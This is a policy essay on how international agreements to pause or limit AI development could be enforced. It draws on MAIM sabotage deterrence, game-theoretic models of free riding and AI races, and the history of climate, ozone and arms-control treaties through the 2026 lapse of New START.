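In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher threat. If a state tries to dominate others by building superintelligence, its rivals should be ready to disable the project. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

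According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of sabotage consider it much cheaper and more likely to work than alternatives such as investing heavily in a race. Sabotage also avoids one weakness of threatening to resume development, because a state can attack a rival's project without building a dangerous system of its own.

Critics object that nobody has defined the red line, which is hard to draw because AI capabilities grow gradually and the same data centre can serve customers or train a more powerful model. Deterrence also requires a government to believe that its rivals fear its project enough to attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states should make the steps of escalation clear in advance and use AI-assisted inspections to distinguish acceptable projects from threatening ones. This would help, but deterrence would then need some of the same cooperation as a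 negotiated pause.

A government could also wrongly conclude that its rival was training a dangerous model in a particular data centre. It could miss a real project too, since researchers can develop better algorithms without a huge cluster of chips, and more efficient methods may eventually let them train advanced models across many smaller sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently.

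The most serious objection is that attacks could escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat bombing as a last resort and recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage even during wars, and AI may help developers repair software flaws. If quieter attacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war.

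Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject the proposal, because an unrestrained race would also increase the danger of nuclear war and they cannot say which danger is greater. They think sabotage deserves the most serious consideration if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage is close. An unexplained reading from one data centre is much weaker evidence than that.

### From an alarm back to compliance

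Suppose A and B are in month 6 of the pause in Gan's example, and A has the lead. A's response window is 10.25 months. Inspectors visit every two months, and on one visit they find that a data centre in B has used much more electricity than its declared work requires.

B could have begun a secret advance just after the previous visit, so A should assume it has only 8.25 months left. If A needs two months to restart its programme, it must decide within 6.25 months. The same calculation would leave 3.1 months in month 18 of the pause and 1.74 months in month 24, so the parties need to shorten their deadlines as the pause continues.

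**Judging the finding.** Before the visit, A thought there was a 5 per cent chance that B was attempting a breakout. Such visits raise an alarm in half of real cases and 10 per cent of innocent ones. The alarm raises the chance that B is attempting one to about 21 per cent. This is too high for A to ignore, but if A restarted immediately, it would be wrong about four times out of five.

**Consultation.** A privately asks B for an explanation within two weeks. To protect A while the two sides talk, the agreement requires B to preserve the data centre's records and stop the disputed work. B blames unusually high customer demand but delays giving inspectors the records.

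**Limited response.** A uses the suspension clause to withhold its next shipment of chips, and tells B it will release the shipment once inspectors have seen the records. It also prepares to restart its own programme, and warns that it will do so if B still refuses access after another month. B lets the inspectors in. Their closer examination detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites. The records point to an unauthorized training run, which raises the chance that B is cheating to 83 per cent. A clean result would have lowered it to less than 3 per cent.

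**Return to compliance.** B admits that one of its laboratories trained a model for five weeks without permission. Inspectors watch the laboratory delete the model, and A releases the chips. B switches off the data centre for three months and accepts monthly inspections there for a year. A keeps its programme ready to restart until the shutdown ends, then stands it down. The agreement permitted each of A's measures, so B has no violation by A to retaliate against.

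## What changes when there are many parties?

An agreement among many parties is harder to keep because each can gain by staying out while the others hold back, which economists call free riding. With only two parties, each can punish the other for racing by racing too. But if one of ten parties defects, the other nine may still be better off holding back, and the defector then goes unpunished.

### How many will cooperate

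Suppose ten identical parties each choose whether to hold back. A party that holds back gives up 1, and its restraint gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. It therefore loses 0.6 by holding back, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten hold back, each gains 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

Parties can join or leave a pact freely, and its members hold back only if doing so makes them better off as a group. When k members hold back, each member gets 0.4k − 1 and each outsider gets 0.4k.

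| Members holding back | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – |

If only two parties join the agreement, each would lose by holding back, so neither does. If three join, they hold back and each gains 0.2. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then stop holding back and the leaver would get nothing. A fourth party gets 1.2 by staying outside and would get only 0.6 by joining.

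A pact of all ten breaks down for the same reason. The first party to leave raises its payoff from 3 to 3.6. The other nine still gain 2.6 each from holding back, so they continue, and the next party then has a reason to leave. Departures stop when three members remain. Their restraint is worth a total of 9 to the ten parties, with most of that going to the seven outsiders, compared with 30 from full cooperation.

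The stable group is the smallest one that can gain from its own restraint, which here has three members (1/0.4 = 2.5, rounded up). More parties join when there is less to gain from cooperating. If each party's restraint were worth only 0.11 to each party, the group would benefit only if all ten joined. All ten would then join, but each would gain just 0.1.

The economist Scott Barrett developed this theory for environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concluded from each of two models that treaties nobody can enforce achieve little. A paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through a version in which ten countries also choose how much pollution to cut. Three countries again form the stable pact. A fourth would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The pact achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain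 from cooperation.

The number three depends on the assumed costs and benefits, and other versions of the model produce anything from no members to full participation. The more robust finding is that such a treaty does little to improve countries' welfare when many are involved.

Repeated dealings may not solve the problem, because the injured parties may renegotiate instead of carrying out their threat to punish. In the example, nine parties that stopped holding back to punish the tenth would each give up 2.6. Barrett finds in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that full cooperation may be impossible among three or more parties that can renegotiate, however patient they are.

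### Staying out of an AI pact

A developer outside an AI pact may gain even more than the outsider in this example, because it can draw customers, researchers and investors away from the members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind faster rivals.

Real parties also differ in size. Three developers could achieve a great deal if they trained nearly all of the most capable models and the rest were far behind. Such concentration may become less likely. Chatham House, a London policy institute, sees trends in 2025 and early 2026 that could make it harder for one or two actors to dominate the AI industry.

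A small pact would also achieve less against some AI dangers than against pollution. If three countries cut their emissions, the air is cleaner than it would have been. But if three developers refuse to build a dangerous capability and a fourth builds it, their refusal may only have delayed it.

Open-weight models make this problem worse because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. A single release can give everyone what one party built. Members of a pact could refuse to buy an outsider's products, but they would find it much harder to stop people from copying a free file. Members that publish their own models also help outsiders catch up.

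Complete openness could, however, remove the reason to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that immediately publish every advance in capability. None can get ahead of the others, and each shares fully in the danger its research creates, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies publish after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement can use what the companies publish.

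Free riding can even slow AI down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay a product to learn from their rivals' experiments, but may also release it too early when being first brings a large advantage.

### Compliance and depth

Membership and compliance are not enough to show that an agreement works. The agreement also needs depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it.

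Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to support a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. Even a threat to suspend it forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent.

The history of trade agreements fits this argument. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a losing country can no longer block a ruling or the retaliation that follows.

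*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how retaliation worked in a dispute over American steel tariffs. The WTO ruled against the tariffs, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the retaliation was due to start. The EU could aim its response at one country, whereas a country that responds to a polluter by polluting more hurts everybody.

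Defenders of modest agreements reply that governments can start with easy promises and tighten them once they have joined, gathered data and gained some experience of working together. The designers of the main ozone treaty and the first climate treaty with emission limits both hoped for this, but the results were very different.

### Montreal: a shallow treaty that deepened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. They quoted Barrett's 1994 judgement that the protocol might not have improved much on what countries would have done without it.

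But governments kept strengthening the protocol. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended it seven times, and it was clear that the protocol would protect the ozone layer. Writing in 2008, Barrett gave much of the credit to its design.

The protocol banned trade with non-members in the restricted chemicals and in products containing them. Such a ban can turn participation into an assurance game, in which a party does better to join if enough others have. In the ten-party example, joining lowers a party's payoff by 0.6 on balance. If each member's trade ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.16, an outsider facing three members loses 0.48 and stays out, but one facing four loses 0.64 and does better to join. Each new member then increases the pressure on the rest until all ten have joined.

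The threat to ban trade with non-members was credible because production would otherwise have moved to those countries, which gave members their own reason to impose the ban. They never had to impose it on a country for staying out. When Russia, a member, threatened to break the rules, the others made clear that they might restrict its trade too. In Barrett's view, a penalty large enough to keep a country in a treaty will usually be large enough to make it comply.

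Developing countries received more time to make their cuts and, from 1990, money from a fund to cover the costs. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007. Conditions for cooperation on ozone were also unusually good, because CFCs threatened to cause many deaths from skin cancer, replacing them was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements.

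An AI pact could copy the trade restrictions, for instance by denying outsiders chips or access to members' markets. Substitutes would be harder to find, because a developer that gives up a more powerful model has no equally profitable safe product to sell instead.

### Kyoto: leaving instead of complying

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average in 2008–12. Its designers expected later agreements to lower the limits and include developing countries. But the United States never ratified it, and developing countries joined without having to limit their emissions.

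The American decision also weakened the treaty for those who stayed. Canada and Japan feared losing business to countries without limits, and before ratifying they demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land. Russia and other former communist countries had received limits well above their actual emissions, and could sell the surplus to countries that exceeded theirs.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. In 2005 they were about 30 per cent above that target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to it, or refuse to take part. Barrett objected that the penalty relied on violators to punish themselves. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year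 later, days before the first period ended.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part met their targets, nine of them only with the help of the treaty's trading mechanisms. But the country with the largest gap to close had left, and many of those that remained had promised little. This is the pattern that Downs and colleagues warned about.

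Kyoto also shows that conditional promises may not persuade others to cooperate. Before the negotiations, the EU offered to cut its emissions by 15 per cent if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the EU settled for 8 per cent. An AI company that offers to pause if every competitor does protects itself from exploitation in the same way, but the offer doesn't give competitors a reason to accept if they would rather race.

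### Paris: pledges and review

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted almost every country by letting each choose its own target. Members must report their progress and submit a new target every five years, but they face no penalty for missing one.

Many countries have struggled to meet even these requirements. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, found that only 13 of 195 parties submitted new targets by the February 2025 deadline, though many others did so later. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, from the UN Environment Programme, projected 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries met all their pledges. Countries are therefore not on course to meet their pledges, and even meeting them would not achieve the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

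The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Both departures were lawful and carried no penalty under the agreement. An AI agreement that relied on the United States would need to survive changes of government, or at least give the other members enough warning to respond.

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested the review process in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Groups of players set a joint target, pledged contributions and then decided how much to pay. Reviewing the pledges affected the targets and pledges more than the amounts players paid. Public reviews of AI companies' safety promises could have the same weakness if the results have no consequences.

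### When nobody knows where catastrophe begins

In the examples so far, each act of restraint has brought the same benefit. Cooperation can be easier if catastrophe begins at a definite threshold and the parties know where it is.

Suppose ten parties will each lose 6 unless together they provide at least 10 units of restraint, and each party loses 1 for every unit it provides. If everyone knows this, they can agree to provide one unit each. A party that withheld its unit would lose 6 instead of 1, so it has no reason to cheat as long as it trusts the others to contribute.

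Now suppose the parties know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 units. Within that range, each additional unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The party that contributes it gives up 1 and gains 0.6, so each party does better to contribute nothing. If all of them contributed 1.5 units, they would eliminate the danger and each be 4.5 better off, but each would gain by breaking that agreement. If the range narrowed to between 9 and 11, an additional unit within it would be worth 3 to the party contributing it, and each party would again have a reason to contribute.

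In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg let groups of ten people announce targets and pledges before paying to avoid a shared loss. Most groups that knew the total needed reached it, while groups that knew only a wide range for the total almost always fell short. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), groups often succeeded when the range was narrow enough.

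Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become catastrophically dangerous. Governments can negotiate a limit on training, but this does not create the same incentive to comply as a known threshold would, because a party that goes slightly over the limit will not expect disaster. Research that shows more precisely where the danger begins could therefore help cooperation more than further evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be.

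### More companies, less safety

Adding competitors can also make each of them less careful, as it does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to build human-level AI. In its model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so development accelerates and catastrophe becomes more likely.

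When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose ten firms race for a prize of 10, each with an equal chance of winning, and there is a 40 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 5. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. A firm that quit would give up its chance at the prize, and if its exit lowered the risk to 38 per cent, its expected payoff would be −1.9. Each firm therefore keeps racing, although all ten would be better off if nobody did.

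Gan reaches a similar result in a model where each laboratory has its own computing power, so adding a laboratory takes no resources from the others. The figures below assume that three racing laboratories face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, which is a high-end scenario estimate.

| Laboratories | Share of computing power each spends on making AI more capable | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
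| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |

The table assumes that each laboratory contributes less to the danger as others join. If each new laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, laboratories may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

The two papers differ on what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a company that credibly commits to slowing down can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's example, one of three laboratories cuts its capability research almost to zero, and the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, but a rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce it to 6 per cent.

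Rivals may even speed up when one laboratory slows down slightly. In Gan's model with three laboratories, they slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each surviving laboratory keeps anyway. With four laboratories, the prize must be more than eight times that amount. One laboratory's restraint is therefore less likely to slow the others when there are many of them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that reducing the number of firms could make the race safer in some circumstances. Giving each firm more resources can also help when there are few firms, because they can then do more safety work, but it increases the risk when there are many. A cautious public project might also lead private firms to slow down. Mergers would leave fewer parties to negotiate with, but they would also concentrate power over AI, and a government can't merge its own companies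 with those of a rival state.

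## Why did some arms agreements hold and others collapse?

Arms agreements have tended to hold while the parties had little use for the weapons they gave up, and to collapse once one party wanted those weapons more than it wanted its rival's restraint. Inspections affected whether a dissatisfied government left openly or stayed in and cheated, but they rarely changed what governments wanted.

The cases below run from the 1922 battleship limits to the expiry of the last US-Russian nuclear treaty in February 2026. The facts that matter in each case are what a party could gain by cheating, what the others could see, how quickly they could respond, who was outside the agreement and what ended it.

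### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. Burr and Montford (2003) trace the history in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. Experts from both sides then met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

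In August, President Eisenhower responded with his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). He offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then renew the suspension a year at a time if inspectors were at work and wider arms control was making progress.

All three countries rushed to test in the weeks before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days afterwards. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that these later tests released the United States from its offer. He kept the suspension anyway and called on Moscow to do the same, and the Soviet Union stopped testing. If he had followed the grim trigger rule, the moratorium would have ended within days.

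The promises then grew looser. N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that in August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to test unless the "Western Powers" did. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that later that year the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, advised colleagues to think of the moratorium as running from week to week. Eisenhower let it formally expire on 31 December. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) left the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first.

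France had never joined the moratorium on nuclear testing. N.Z. Press Association's *French Bomb* quoted officials in Paris who did not consider their country bound, and France exploded four bombs in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. The Soviet pledge did not make clear whether French tests counted as Western ones. In May 1961 Moscow threatened to resume testing if France continued, and Khrushchev later claimed that every NATO member shared the results. But France held no tests between that threat and the Soviet resumption, so its earlier tests look more like a pretext than a cause.

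Meanwhile, the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted inspectors on the ground to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over their visits. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that the Geneva experts had greatly underestimated how hard it was to tell the two apart. The two sides came closer in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory.

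The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it began a series of more than 40 tests in two months. It blamed the Berlin crisis, which the White House (1961) accused it of creating. In an estimate a week later, published as the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet military wanted tests most urgently for missile defence, and that Western firmness over Berlin added a political motive. Moscow had probably made the decision in late July, after preparing its test sites for many months. In the spring, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

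The United States began testing underground within about two weeks of the first Soviet test. Kennedy offered to end all tests that produced fallout and kept the offer open until 9 September, but Khrushchev refused, arguing that the West was better prepared to continue underground. American tests in the atmosphere, which Kennedy considered essential for larger weapons, did not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series started.

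Kennedy explained part of this delay in his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). His government had considered keeping its laboratories permanently ready to test but found this impossible, because leading scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never take place. Parties to an AI pause would face a similar problem if they tried to keep their programmes ready to restart. They might manage better, since serving customers and doing safety research would keep their staff and chips busy.

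Despite the late response, Kennedy judged that the Soviet tests had not given Moscow nuclear superiority, although another series might if the West did nothing. He vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

The three governments eventually avoided the inspection dispute by agreeing to a narrower ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests, so both sides could keep improving their weapons. France and China ignored the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years, but the original parties did not resume atmospheric testing.

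### Two speeches in 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant mainly for the battlefield. The United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Bush acted unilaterally but challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps, as Koch (2018) recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. Mikhail Gorbachev largely matched the cuts eight days later. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin repeated the Soviet pledge for Russia and somewhat expanded it, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*.

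The two sides moved quickly because both wanted fewer of these weapons. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter describe a shared fear that warheads would fall into the wrong hands as the Soviet Union broke apart. An opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some warheads. The United States had less need for nuclear weapons overseas, and its military chiefs had first proposed even deeper cuts at sea. A country that cheated would mostly have kept weapons it found costly and dangerous to store.

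The speeches set no starting totals and provided for no inspections. Gorbachev had also proposed a binding treaty that each side could verify, but Washington was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. The two sides then disagreed about what counted as "central storage", where some of the withdrawn warheads were to go. The United States took it to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could use the warheads, while Russia included any store run by a particular department of its defence ministry, even at naval bases. In 2007 the head of that department said Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary.

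Russia announced in 2004 that it had cut the Soviet stockpile by 75 per cent. Six months later it said it was no longer bound by what it now called a goodwill gesture, but it still seems to have completed the cuts two or three years later. An unofficial estimate puts the 1991 stockpile at almost 22,000, which implies that about 5,000 remained by the early 2000s. Without a declared starting figure, outsiders cannot check Russia's percentage.

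Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success. The two countries removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons from their arsenals, and in their view no treaty has achieved such deep cuts. Russia reaffirmed the pledges in 2018, but it has acquired missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, which make its remaining restraint harder to judge.

Later presidents could not easily repeat the method. In 2001 George W. Bush offered to cut the American nuclear arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a treaty and got a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed a joint declaration to lower both sides' limits to 1,000 warheads. Moscow refused to consider it without also dealing with missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. An informal offer had worked in 1991 because it met a need the Soviet government already felt.

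### Commercial hacking after 2015

In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. They did not promise to stop spying for national security. The United States had already charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and given itself the power to sanction hackers. Before Xi's visit, US officials hinted that they might use that power.

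The security company FireEye counted successful intrusions by 72 groups that it believed operated from China. The count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline began by mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. The American charges, an anti-corruption campaign in China and a reorganization of its armed forces may all have contributed. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the apparent decline may have come from hackers getting better at hiding.

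By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. A senior official at the National Security Agency said that Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from companies around the world on behalf of Chinese intelligence. China denied the charges. The United States had already imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so it had used some of the pressure that had supported the original bargain.

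Whether an intrusion broke the promise also depended on its purpose, which victims can seldom see. The understanding allowed the theft of an aircraft design to help a defence ministry but not to help a manufacturer, and the same design could serve either.

### Battleships, then cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its members than either the 1991 pledges or the hacking agreement. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy stopped building battleships for ten years, with limited exceptions, and scrapped dozens of capital ships, including some under construction. They also capped the total tonnage of each fleet. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of five to five to three.

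These limits would have been hard to break secretly. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch, and rival navies could start their own long before it was finished. The treaty included every strong navy. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

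The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed to build large cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to end this competition. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, but France and Italy refused the main limits. Japan and Italy also cheated by building cruisers well above the permitted 10,000 tons, and this was harder to see from a distance than an extra ship.

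Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the lower ratio, and the 1930 agreement strengthened their opposition. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi that November, and naval officers killed one of his successors in 1932. The navy then forced out senior officers who had supported the treaties. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave.

Japan used part of the notice period to secretly design the Yamato, the heaviest battleship ever built. But the notice also warned its rivals. Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired.

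### Germ weapons behind a ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is legally binding but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States could rely on nuclear weapons, so the country gave up little more by joining the convention.

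The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme as it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. The same equipment can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons, and satellite images cannot show which it is being used for.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Much stronger evidence of a secret biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. It had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about 17 years.

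The United States suspected cheating long before this. The convention survived because the United States still did not restart its own programme, since germ weapons would have added little to its nuclear deterrent.

Secrecy also prevented honest parties from proving they had complied. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, said that until he visited American sites in December 1991, he had believed the United States was still making germ weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheaters while exposing defence research and company secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets.

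### Missiles under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had some of the most intrusive inspections of any arms agreement. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, including some they had only recently deployed. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants.

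The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American intelligence, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile later in the decade. It flew the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile that could reach banned ranges. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. President Trump withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched missile at a range the treaty had banned.

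China had never joined the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. Putin complained as early as 2007 that other countries could have weapons Russia had renounced, and American officials openly wanted such missiles for use against China.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. Even with inspections, the two sides disagreed about what to count. The United States had converted some launchers and bombers so they could no longer use nuclear weapons. Moscow did not accept all these conversions as valid, and by its count the United States was 101 over the limit on launchers and bombers. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik,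 repeats this charge.

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia did not let them resume after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to observe the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Russia and the United States had already used in 2021.

### Since February 2026

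In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reported, and said he wanted a better agreement that included China.

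Moscow then declared both sides free to choose their next steps, but promised to act responsibly. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva was still blaming Washington for the failure to extend the treaty (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire*, 2026). When the six months ended in August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to hold talks under the existing conditions.

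Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported no major breakthrough. The three leaders agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication system. China still wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first. It has just over 600 warheads, while they each have more than 5,000, counting those awaiting dismantlement. Averre (2026) writes in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that the three governments have yet to decide what they would negotiate about.

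Experts told Reuters that the United States and Russia could each deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. The two countries stopped exchanging detailed data in 2023, so neither can easily tell whether the other is still holding back or has slowly started to build up.

### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | What others could see | Speed of a response | Important outsiders | What ended it |
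|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Better warheads and missile defence | Most tests, but not preparations | Two weeks underground, eight months in the atmosphere | France | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Tactical nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Small at the time | Very little | Slow, but neither side felt much urgency | China | No clear end; Russia's commitment is doubtful |
| Obama–Xi understanding, 2015 | Valuable trade secrets | Some intrusions, seldom their purpose | Months or years, through charges and sanctions | Other countries' hackers | No formal end; US alleged violations by 2018 |
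| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A few ships, after years of work | Ships, but not their exact weight | Fast enough to build in reply | No leading navy | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Large in Soviet eyes, small in American | Almost nothing | No response in kind | Some smaller states | Still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles useful in Europe and Asia | A great deal until 2001, then less | A test 16 days after leaving | China | US withdrew in 2019 |
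| New START, 2010 | Modest | A great deal until 2020 | Months or years to deploy stored warheads | China | Expired in 2026 |

Monitoring explains how these agreements ended better than it explains why. The withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons continued with almost no monitoring, while Japan left a naval treaty whose main limits everyone could check. But Japan gave notice, and its rivals used the time to prepare. The Soviet Union gave no warning of its germ-weapons programme, and the alleged Russian tests under the INF Treaty began only after inspections had ended.

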